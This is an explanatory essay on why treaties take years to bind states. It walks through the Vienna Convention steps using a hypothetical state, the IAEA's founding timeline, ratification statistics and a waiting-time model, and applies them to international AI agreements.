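# Slow treaty ratification and faster ways for states to join international AI agreements

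## How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It may be called a convention, protocol, covenant or statute, but the name makes no legal difference. States have used treaties to settle borders, lower tariffs, ban weapons and set up international organisations. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature the first treaty on artificial intelligence.

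A government's signature on a treaty usually does not bind its country. The government must first obtain approval at home and then ratify the treaty, which means formally declaring to the other states that it accepts it. Even then, the treaty may not take effect until enough other states have ratified it. These steps can take years, while AI systems change within months. Whether states could begin to take part in an international AI agreement sooner depends on which step causes the delay.

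Most of the rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed the text as *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The United Nations Treaty Section, which looks after more than 550 treaties for the Secretary-General, describes the everyday practice in its *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

### The steps in order

Take an imaginary state, Arvenia, and an imaginary treaty that would oblige each member to keep a register of its largest AI data centres and admit inspectors from a new international agency.

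Sixty governments begin talks in March 2030. In October 2032 they hold a conference and adopt the text, which settles its wording. Under the Vienna Convention, adoption at an international conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside a conference, every state that helped draw up the text must agree. Arvenia votes in favour, but its vote commits it to nothing. Only the procedural clauses, such as those on how to join and when the treaty starts, apply from that day, because they are needed to bring the rest into force.

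The negotiators also name a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the original and receives the formal papers. For treaties of worldwide interest this is often the UN Secretary-General.

In December 2032 Arvenia's foreign minister signs the treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign by virtue of their office, but anyone else needs a document of authority called full powers. Like most treaties with many members, this one is signed "subject to ratification", so Arvenia does not yet have to register its data centres. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), a signatory is entitled to become a party later and to receive the depositary's notices in the meantime. A few treaties let a state bind itself by signature alone, which lawyers call definitive signature.

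Arvenia's government then takes the treaty to its parliament, which approves it in February 2034 and passes a law giving inspectors a right of entry. To ratify the treaty under international law, the government must still draw up an instrument of ratification, a short signed document declaring that the state accepts the treaty, and deliver it to the depositary. Arvenia does so on 1 April 2034, though newspapers might well have reported in February that it had ratified. The *Treaty Handbook* explains that there is generally no time limit for ratifying a treaty that a state has signed, so Arvenia could have waited ten years.

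The treaty still does not bind Arvenia, because its final clauses set an entry threshold of 20 ratifications and Arvenia's is the twelfth. Arvenia is a "contracting state", which has given its consent, and becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it, according to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36*. The twentieth instrument arrives on 10 June 2035, and the treaty enters into force 90 days later, a common interval, on 8 September.

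The number of states that must join before a treaty takes effect varies widely. The 1967 Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees needed six and took effect on the day the sixth joined. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires every state listed in its annex to join, and it is still not in force. If a treaty has no clause on entry into force, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before it takes effect, which is stricter than most thresholds. A state that joins a treaty already in force waits only for whatever interval the treaty sets.

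National implementation is the last step, at least logically. From September 2035, Arvenia must carry out the treaty in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention it cannot use its own law to justify failing to do so. A government that ratifies before passing the necessary laws risks being in breach from the first day, so Arvenia passed its inspection law before it sent off the instrument.

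### What a signatory owes before it ratifies

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A similar duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed", a phrase the Convention does not define.

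This is a narrow duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If Arvenia left a data centre off the register in 2033, it would break no rule, because the register is part of a treaty that does not yet bind it. But other signatories could argue that Arvenia had defeated the treaty's purpose if it destroyed records that inspectors would later need. States could dispute many cases that fall between these two.

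A state that has only signed a treaty can also back out easily. The United States and Israel both signed the statute of the International Criminal Court and later notified the UN that they did not intend to join. The United Nations handbook cites these notices as examples under Article 18. Signature alone therefore does very little for an AI agreement that depends on reporting, inspection or money. It may keep a government from undermining the agreement before it starts, but it does not require the government to take part.

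### Accession

A state that never signed a treaty can usually still join by depositing an instrument of accession. This single step has the same legal effect as ratification. States use it when they have missed the deadline for signing or when domestic circumstances prevented them from signing. The treaty's clauses determine when states can accede. Many environmental treaties allow accession from the day after signature closes, while some disarmament treaties allow it only once they are in force. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines sets no such date, and Equatorial Guinea and the country now called North Macedonia acceded while other states were still signing.

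Accession takes one step instead of two, but it saves little time because the step it removes is the signature, which takes an afternoon. Approval at home is normally still required. In Britain, the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* counts the deposit of an instrument of accession as a form of ratification, so a treaty that Britain wants to accede to goes through Parliament like any other.

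### Approval at home

Each country decides who must approve a treaty. The procedures of the large powers differ widely in how much time they allow and how easily they can stall.

In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee may recommend it, oppose it, pass it on without a view, or do nothing. If the committee recommends approval, the full Senate can attach conditions by simple majority, but the final resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it when all 100 are there. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) also explains that a bill dies at the end of each two-year Congress, while a treaty stays with the Senate. Proceedings on the treaty start again, however, so one that the committee had already reported goes back to the committee.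 Some treaties have stayed in the Senate for decades. The Senate has sent back batches of old treaties several times, including in 1952, and some of them dated from as early as 1910, according to a procedure manual published by the GPO, the government's printing office.

In the United States, the president, rather than the Senate, ratifies treaties. The Senate's vote permits the president to ratify, but the president may still decline. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, stressed this in the U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*. American constitutional law uses the word "treaty" only for international agreements that go to the Senate, and presidents conclude many others as executive agreements.

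In the European Union, the main actor is the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. It authorises negotiations and then signature, and finally adopts the decision that commits the Union. It usually decides by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *International agreements*, but needs unanimity in areas such as taxation. For several types of agreement, the European Parliament must consent before the Council makes its final decision.

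The Council of Europe's AI convention went through these stages recently. The European Union signed it on 5 September 2024, subject to later conclusion (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, 2025). Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of the EU took its final decision on 21 April (*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), and the Union ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The process took a little over 20 months from signature to ratification, with only the last nine weeks coming after Parliament's vote.

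The United Kingdom does not require Parliament to vote in favour of a treaty. A minister lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, meaning days when both Houses sit, so a recess lengthens the period. If neither House objects, the government may ratify. If only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify but must explain why. If the House of Commons objects, a second period of 21 sitting days begins, and the Commons can object again, in theory indefinitely. In exceptional cases a minister can skip the procedure, unless either House has already voted against the treaty.

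In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, submits a treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that legislates between the congress's yearly sessions and normally meets every two months. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision. For other agreements, the State Council's own approval can be enough.

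Approval has two purposes, one of them practical. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects civil nuclear programmes, describes the time between signature and ratification as the opportunity to seek consent at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. British ministries usually have those laws in place before ratifying, according to the UK Parliament's procedural guide *Treaty*. There is less to do where suitable law already exists. For example, the European Commission proposed to implement the AI convention through the EU's AI Act and related Union law, according to EU Monitor.

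The other purpose is democratic consent, and the British case shows that a quick procedure can weaken it. In *Treaty scrutiny*, Lord Goldsmith (2025) sets out the findings of the House of Lords committee he chairs. The Commons has never used its power to delay a treaty, and the Lords has voted against only one, the asylum agreement with Rwanda in January 2024. Witnesses told the committee that Parliament gives treaties little attention because its powers over them are so weak. Ministers reply that the system is flexible and proportionate, and that Parliament has a second chance to consider a treaty when it passes the implementing law. Goldsmith answers that many treaties need no such law, and that when one is needed, the policy choices are already fixed by the time it reaches Parliament.

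That last point seems right, and it applies well beyond Britain. After a state ratifies a treaty, its legislature can still refuse to pass the law needed to implement it, but the state would remain bound and would be in breach. The legislature therefore has a real choice only before ratification. A procedure that lets a state take part earlier may change when the legislature gets that choice, or remove it, and this has to be weighed against the time saved.

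### Four periods of delay

People who call treaties slow may mean any of four periods. The table lists them with the imaginary dates from above, which span seven years from the first talks to the first inspection.

| Period | Begins | Ends | Arvenia's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching agreement | First proposal or talks | Adoption of the text | 31 months |
| Ratifying | Adoption of the text | The state deposits its instrument | 18 months |
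| Waiting for the entry threshold | The state deposits its instrument | Entry into force | 17 months |
| Building the institution | Entry into force, or earlier | The organisation does its main job | 18 months |

Arvenia's own ratification takes about a fifth of the total time. Even if its parliament had approved the treaty in a week, the first inspection would have come no sooner, because the twentieth ratification would still have arrived in June 2035. Arvenia has to wait for other countries to ratify, and the drafters could have shortened that wait by requiring fewer than twenty ratifications.

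The Vienna Convention itself is a real example. It opened for signature in May 1969, and the United Kingdom deposited its ratification in June 1971. The Convention needed 35 states to join before it could enter into force, which happened only in January 1980. Britain spent four-fifths of the time between opening and entry into force waiting for other states.

Reaching agreement is a different kind of delay, because states can't sign, ratify or apply a treaty until it has a text. No joining clause can make rival governments agree on what inspectors may see. Building the institution mostly requires staff, money and working rules. In Arvenia's case, the new agency spends the 18 months after the treaty enters into force hiring inspectors and negotiating access to sites. Much of that work could have started while states were still ratifying.

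## How the IAEA was created and where the years went

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, came into being in July 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. Ratification took nine months of that time. Most of the rest was taken up by a plan that the Soviet Union would not accept and a long period when serious talks had almost stopped. People who want a similar body for AI often mention how long the IAEA took, which makes it easy to assume wrongly that ratification took a decade.

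### A plan without an agreement, 1946 to 1953

The United States, Britain and Canada suggested in November 1945 that the new United Nations should deal with atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed the next month. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly, in its first resolution, created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It asked the commission how to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons and how to protect states that complied from states that cheated, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*.

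The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his country's answer on 14 June. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger the world, starting with control of uranium and thorium. The plan built on an American government report from March, which concluded that inspectors could not keep the world safe if governments ran their own nuclear industries. Baruch added that the authority should punish violators and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its own bombs once the authority was working properly.

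Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and only then discuss controls.

The commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Historians at the US Department of Energy consider the plan effectively dead by early 1947. That June, the Soviet Union proposed a system of reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes, which the United States and its allies rejected as too weak. The commission gave up in 1949, after about 200 sessions.

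Better procedure would probably not have rescued these talks. David Holloway points out in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. In July 1946, during the talks, Congress passed a law barring the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

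Circumstances changed in the early 1950s. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect. American companies had begun to worry about losing nuclear business to British and Canadian rivals. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died that March.

### From Eisenhower's speech to the Statute

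On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed a new agency in a speech to the General Assembly, and his policy became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would hand over some of their uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, and the agency would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped this would slowly shrink the stocks available for bombs. He presented it as a modest start that could proceed without first creating a worldwide system of inspection and control, which had been the sticking point in 1946.

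The Soviet Union held back from the negotiations for most of 1954. It wanted the powers to renounce the use of nuclear weapons first, and suggested alternating meetings between that subject and the agency, according to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a declassified account prepared for the 1956 conference. It also objected that power reactors produce bomb material as a by-product, so spreading the technology would increase the supply of that material. This was a good objection, and the American diplomats had no real answer to it. On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation. The Soviet government dropped its precondition in November and agreed to join the negotiations on 18 July 1955.

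By then a small group had done much of the drafting. Britain supplied a first text in December 1954, and eight states worked on it in Washington the following year: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five were included because of their uranium. The group planned to agree on a text and set up the agency before inviting other states.

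In August 1955 the eight sponsors sent their draft to 84 governments. Many complained at the General Assembly that autumn that they would have too little say in the text and in how the agency was run. In response, the sponsors brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and promised a conference open to all. The twelve wrote the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, in about seven weeks, from 27 February to 18 April 1956. A conference of 82 states opened in New York on 20 September and approved the text on 23 October with few substantive changes.

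Opening up the process added fourteen months, counted from the first circulated draft to the approved text. That was longer than ratification took, and the agency's structure hardly changed. But the delay won support. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) noted with some amazement in *Atoms for Peace* that all the states at the conference backed the result. Seventy of them signed it on 26 October, the first day they could, and ten more signed within the 90 days allowed, the latter figure according to the IAEA's table.

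### Counting the months

The table sorts these dates into the four periods of delay, starting with the creation of the UN commission. The time spent ratifying and the time spent waiting for the entry threshold differ by state, so the table uses Guatemala, the first country to ratify.

| Period | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching agreement, first attempt and lull | 24 January 1946 | 8 December 1953 | 94½ |
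| Reaching agreement, second attempt | 8 December 1953 | 23 October 1956 | 34½ |
| Ratifying (Guatemala) | 23 October 1956 | 29 March 1957 | 5 |
| Waiting for the entry threshold (Guatemala) | 29 March 1957 | 29 July 1957 | 4 |
| **Total to entry into force** | | | **138** |
| Building the institution, up to its first General Conference | 29 July 1957 | 1 October 1957 | 2 |

Reaching agreement took 129 of the 138 months, or 93 per cent. Ratifying and waiting for entry into force took the other nine, and the split between them varied by country. The Soviet Union took five and a half months to ratify and then waited almost four. The United States took the full nine to ratify and had no wait, because the Statute entered into force on the day it deposited its instrument. Counting from Hiroshima in August 1945 would add about five and a half months, all to the time spent reaching agreement.

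The Vienna historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took over a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority. She is right, and she makes no claim about ratification. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute for France, is more precise in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). He counts more than ten years from the launch of the idea of international control to the adoption of the Statute, before any state had ratified it. Neither figure is evidence that national approval is slow. If every government had been able to bind itself by signing on the first day, the Statute would have entered into force in October 1956 instead of July 1957.

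Individual countries could still be slow. Uruguay signed in October 1956 and ratified in January 1963, more than six years later. This did not delay the agency, which needed only some of its signatories to ratify before it could start.

### Why the last stage was quick

Article XXI of the IAEA Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. These were the leading nuclear countries of the time, and an agency meant to distribute nuclear material would have been of little use without them. Because any three of the five were enough, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could block the treaty alone. The 1996 test-ban treaty requires ratification by every state on a specified list, and it has still not entered into force.

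The deposit dates in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) show that ratification by enough of the five named powers was the last part of the threshold to be met. The eighteenth ratification arrived on 16 July 1957, but only one of the five, the Soviet Union, had ratified by then. Britain, the United States, Canada and France deposited their instruments on 29 July, together with Brazil and Australia, and the Statute entered into force that day with 26 ratifications.

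The requirement that three of the five named powers ratify therefore accounted for the last thirteen days. The eight-nation draft of 1955 had the same requirement but asked for only eight ratifications in total. On the actual dates, that lower total would have made no difference, because three of the five had not ratified until 29 July. Dropping the requirement as well would have brought the Statute into force two months earlier, on 31 May, when Afghanistan became the eighth state to ratify. These calculations assume that governments would have ratified on the same days under other rules, which is doubtful, since six countries submitted their ratifications together, probably not by chance.

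The Statute also imposed very few obligations on member states. Fischer explains that the only legal duty that came with membership was to pay a share of the agency's costs. The agency's whole budget for 1958 was about $3.5 million. Members had to accept inspections only if they took the agency's help, and they did not have to trade nuclear goods through it. A parliament had little reason to spend years on such a treaty, particularly when its government expected cheap energy and new technology in return.

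Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator, wanted a broad framework that left awkward details, such as the site of the headquarters, for the IAEA to settle once it existed. According to the US State Department, he chose this approach to get the agency started as soon as possible. The Statute also gave states a reason to sign promptly. Those that signed within 90 days could become members just by ratifying, while latecomers needed approval from both the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, and the General Conference, where all members sit.

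### The Preparatory Commission

The drafters arranged for work on the agency to begin before any state had ratified the Statute. An annex created a Preparatory Commission, and only that annex took effect on the day the Statute opened for signature, 26 October 1956, five months before Guatemala's ratification. The commission is an early example of an interim body, a temporary organisation that works before the treaty creating the permanent one is in force.

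The IAEA's Preparatory Commission consisted of the twelve states that had drafted the Statute and six that the conference elected. It could borrow from the United Nations, and the agency would repay the loan. If that was not enough, governments could advance money and deduct it from their future contributions. This let the commission hire staff before members owed the agency anything.

The commission's staff, under the Swiss diplomat Paul Jolles, worked seven days a week and often late into the night. They drafted the first programme and budget, rules of procedure and an agreement with the United Nations, while the commission chose 13 members of the first Board. In July and August 1957 the staff moved to temporary offices in a Vienna music academy. When the General Conference met on 1 October, two months after entry into force, it could approve a finished set of documents.

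Under the Statute, the Board had to submit the budget to the General Conference, but the Board could not be complete until the conference had elected some of its members. The staff's solution was to hold a short regular session for the elections, let the new Board endorse the papers, and then call the conference back in special session to approve them.

The commission saved time because it did nine months of preparation while states were still ratifying. It had no power to inspect anything or to handle nuclear material, which is probably why governments were happy to let it start on signature alone. Drafters of an AI treaty could create a similar commission to hire staff, write technical standards and plan inspections during ratification. The inspections themselves would be much harder to start early, because they need legal rights of entry in each country.

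### What the agency could not do in 1957

The new agency was very different from today's nuclear inspectorate. It uses the term "safeguards" for the inspections, records and reports that check whether nuclear material goes into weapons. The Statute gave inspectors access at all times to all relevant places, data and people, but safeguards applied only to projects that the agency assisted or where the states concerned asked for them. India, which opposed extensive controls, had secured wording that limited the agency's rights to what was relevant to each project.

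Few such projects came along. The United States preferred to supply friendly countries directly and apply its own controls, and by the end of 1959 it had nuclear agreements with 42 of them. The agency also never worked as the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 and Britain 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Fischer judged that the agency had almost no bearing on the arms race for nearly forty years.

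The wider inspections came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which was first signed in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. After joining, each of these states must negotiate a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA before inspections under the treaty can begin. The agency later sought wider access through an Additional Protocol, which some states have applied provisionally.

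If the IAEA's main job is to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them, building the institution therefore took far longer than the two months in the table. More than twelve years passed between the Statute's entry into force and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, longer than the whole period from the UN commission of 1946 to the agency's opening. Faster ratification of the Statute in 1957 would not have shortened that gap, because the states had not yet agreed to be inspected.

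At the 1956 conference, Thailand proposed that any state should be able to ask for safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Some delegates found this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected, and a drafting committee did not bother to say how the agency would recover the cost. The resulting clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

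### The IAEA as a model for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating technology when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) calls for an international body with technical staff who could examine the work of AI laboratories. He argues that the United Nations has done this before through the IAEA, created in 1957 to work inside the places that handle nuclear material. But he conflates the agency's founding with the standing presence in many countries that he admires, which rests largely on safeguards agreements made after 1970.

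Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in an interview with a Russian state news agency, published as РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

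Zaidi and Dafoe think the nuclear case is worth studying, but they list many differences between it and AI. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. AI is already in use across the economy, and it is harder to verify from outside than a nuclear test or a missile deployment. No event like Hiroshima has made its danger plain. Some of the differences would make agreement easier now than in the 1940s. They wrote in 2021 that the great powers of the 1940s knew less about each other than today's do and had more sharply opposed interests.

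Röhrlich warns against drawing such contrasts too sharply. The people who founded the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of their technology as governments are about AI, and several of them believed that they could not stop the bomb from spreading. Kozyulin's objection could have been made in 1946. Nuclear technology also had no clear line between peaceful and military use. States had to negotiate one, and many later crises were disputes about where it lay. This history weakens the claim that AI is uniquely ungovernable, but it does not make AI any easier to inspect.

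Supporters of an AI agency can point out that bitter rivals went from a speech to an approved text for the IAEA in under three years, and that states ratified it even though the Suez war and the Soviet intervention in Hungary broke out within days of the signing. Agreement can come faster still when interests align, as they did on two IAEA conventions in the months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Sceptics can reply that the strong plan of 1946 failed completely, and that the version that succeeded left out nearly everything that made governments nervous. The sceptics' argument is stronger if the proposed agency is supposed to inspect AI laboratories from its first day, because a light treaty that passed through parliaments in nine months is poor evidence of how long a demanding one would take.

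Some writers accept the sceptics' history and draw practical advice from it. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suggests that targeted partial measures may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and wants AI agreements designed to make giving it up easier. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the Oxford AI governance specialist Robert Trager sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes instead an international standards body modelled on those that oversee global finance.

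If Trager is right, AI is still at the stage in the first row of the table, where faster ratification would not help. The IAEA's founders got past that stage by settling for a weak agency, which grew stronger over the next thirteen years as states found new reasons to accept inspection. An AI agency could start the same way, but its supporters would have to explain why they expect to have thirteen years to strengthen it.

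## How long ratification takes and what delays it

States took nine months to bring the IAEA Statute into force, which is fast for a treaty open to the whole world. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) compiles the dates on which states joined 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018. Half of the signatures came within 35 days of a treaty's adoption, but the median ratification came about five years after adoption. The average was about eight years, because some states joined decades late. The treaties that entered into force took a median of 4.4 years to do so.

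States ratified some treaties much faster than others. The median ratification came 328 days after adoption for the Paris Agreement on climate change, but 4,812 days, or more than 13 years, after adoption for the UN Watercourses Convention, which covers rivers and lakes that countries share. These medians exclude states that never ratified, so they make joining look quicker than it was.

### The chance of ratifying in a given year

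Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2010) included states that had not ratified. For *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics*, published in the British Journal of Political Science, they paired 180 countries with 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000. For each pair, they recorded year by year whether a country still outside the treaty joined it. They counted accession and other forms of binding consent as ratification.

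According to the study's *Web Appendix*, a country had a 1.8 per cent chance of ratifying a treaty in the year the treaty opened and a 2.3 per cent chance in each of the next two years. The annual chance fell to about 1 per cent from the fourth year and to almost nothing after 16 years. On average, three countries had ratified a treaty after one year, eight after two, 12 after three, 15 after four and 17 after five. At that pace, the IAEA would have waited more than five years for the 18 ratifications it needed.

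These numbers probably understate how readily states would join a treaty that most governments care about. All 255 treaties were legally open to every country, but 142 of them had an obvious regional focus. Landlocked Mongolia, for example, had no reason to join a treaty about pollution on the coasts of the north-east Atlantic, but each year it stayed out lowered the average.

Countries also differed widely in how many of the treaties they ratified. By 2000 France and Germany had each ratified 132 and Britain 126, while the United States had ratified 74, China 50 and India 49. Those last three were still above the average of 35. But an AI agreement would need the United States and China more than it would need most other countries, and both had ratified far fewer treaties than the big European states.

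The study offers little evidence about security agreements. A government ratifying a treaty on migratory birds need not worry that a rival will cheat and gain a military lead, but it also has little reason to hurry. A government that feels threatened may move quickly. The 2 per cent figure is best read as the pace of routine diplomacy, when a treaty is one of many and nobody at home is pressing for it.

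### Why governments sign quickly and ratify slowly

In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of states that had signed a UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131. Many then took a long time to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz describe this episode in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, which examines 52 worldwide treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They argue that diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to the text and to the compromises they struck with colleagues from other countries, so they press their governments to sign.

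Elsig and Milewicz compared the size of each country's mission to the United Nations with its record of signing and ratifying treaties. For 13 prominent treaties, they also counted the delegates at the talks. Each extra delegate made a country between 1.5 and 5.3 per cent more likely to sign, depending on the other factors in the model, but had no reliable effect on ratification. They explain that parliaments, parties and interest groups matter more at the ratification stage, and that diplomats have little influence over these groups.

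A government that already wants a treaty may send more people to negotiate it, which could partly explain the link between delegation size and signature. Even so, bringing more countries into the drafting of an AI agreement would probably produce more signatures, but it might not speed up ratification.

This study does cover security treaties, which states were 18 to 19 per cent more likely to ratify than human rights treaties and 43 to 45 per cent more likely to ratify than environmental ones. That is mildly encouraging, but the security group also includes treaties on crime and diplomatic relations, and a convention against organised crime constrains a great power much less than a limit on its weapons. The comparison is also relative, so it doesn't show how many years a security treaty would take to ratify.

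### What happens at home

*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) looked at 2,595 bilateral investment treaties from 1959 to 2007. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. By 2007 almost 80 per cent were in force, and more than 90 per cent of those had taken effect within five years. Some never took effect, including the 14 that Brazil signed in the 1990s and did not ratify. The US Senate quickly approved the investment treaty signed with Russia in 1992, but it stalled in the Russian parliament, where the oil lobby opposed it.

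Haftel and Thompson scored each country by how hard its constitution makes ratification, from no vote in the legislature to a supermajority. They assumed that the country with the higher hurdle would determine how long ratification took. Their model predicts that almost all treaties enter into force within five years if neither country needs a vote, but only about half do if one of them needs a majority in two houses. Treaties also took longer when more people in a political system could block a decision. They took less time between allies and between countries with larger economies, whose governments have more staff to spot problems in advance. American negotiators told the researchers that a partner's failure to ratify usually surprised them.

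Because investment treaties closely resemble one another, this is good evidence that domestic politics causes delay. But they are a poor model for a worldwide security agreement. They have only two parties, so there is no entry threshold to wait for, and neither government can avoid blame by being one of many members. Haftel and Thompson suggest that a leader might sign a treaty with many members while expecting someone else to block it, and so get the credit without the blame. Legislative hurdles probably delay both kinds of treaty, since they apply whatever a treaty is about.

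The content of a treaty also affects how quickly countries ratify it. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, classed 220 environmental treaties as "hard" or "soft". A hard treaty had at least two of three features: measurable targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds that a country would ratify in a given year were almost 24 per cent lower for a hard treaty than for a soft one. They were also about a third lower in countries that required a legislative supermajority than in those whose legislatures had no vote. Requiring a simple majority made no clear difference, unlike for the investment treaties. A country that needed only a simple majority for a soft treaty was more than twice as likely to ratify in a given year as one that needed a supermajority for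 a hard treaty.

An AI treaty with inspections would count as a hard treaty, and in the United States it would need a supermajority if it went to the Senate. Spilker and Koubi expect hardness to matter less where countries can punish a violation by committing the same violation themselves. This is difficult with pollution, because a country that pollutes in retaliation also harms itself. It is easier with arms control, and perhaps with limits on AI training, so their result may overstate the problem for AI treaties.

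It is also unclear whether inspections themselves deter governments from joining. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) examined the features of more than 200 environmental treaties separately and found that precise obligations reduced participation, while monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance, similar to the IAEA's help with nuclear energy, clearly increased participation.

Elections can also delay ratification. *Essays on International Environmental Agreements* (Nazarova, 2022) reviews earlier evidence that leaders in developed countries put off ratifying environmental treaties until after an election, because businesses may see a treaty as something like a new tax. Leaders in developing countries were more likely to ratify before an election, since a treaty could bring money or technology.

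### How the entry threshold adds to the wait

A treaty can be slow to start even if no country is especially slow. Suppose *n* states may join, and each independently ratifies at the same constant yearly rate *r*. A rate of 0.02 gives each state about a 2 per cent chance of ratifying in any year, and a rate of 0.2 gives about 18 per cent.

At first, all *n* states are outside the treaty, so ratifications arrive at a combined rate of *n* × *r*, and the first takes 1/(*nr*) years on average. That leaves *n* − 1 states, so the second takes another 1/((*n* − 1)*r*) years. Adding up these gaps gives the expected wait for ratification number *k*:

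**expected wait = (1/r) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))**

The table applies this to some invented treaties. The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| States that may join | Ratifications needed | Yearly rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 5 | 0.02 | 1.3 years |
| 21 | 5 | 0.02 | 13 years |
| 190 | 60 | 0.02 | 19 years |
| 44 | 35 | 0.2 | 8 years |
| 44 | 44 | 0.2 | 22 years |

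A treaty open to 190 states reaches five ratifications ten times faster than one open to 21, because more governments could be among the first five. A treaty open to few states therefore needs a lower threshold, or states more eager to ratify, to enter into force as quickly.

The last two rows show how much longer ratification takes when every state must ratify. These 44 states are ten times as willing as those in the rows above, yet they still need 22 years. The first 35 take about eight years and the last nine take another 14, including five years for the final state. Requiring any 35 of the 44 to ratify, instead of all of them, would cut the time by almost two-thirds.

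The formula fits the early years of the environmental treaties surprisingly well. With 180 states and a rate of 0.02, it predicts about 4, 7, 10, 14 and 17 ratifications after one to five years, and the real averages were 3, 8, 12, 15 and 17. Some of the fit is luck, because the number of independent countries more than doubled between 1950 and 2000. The fit would get worse in later years, because the real rate fell as treaties aged. An estimate of 19 years is therefore probably too short for an ordinary treaty that needs 60 ratifications.

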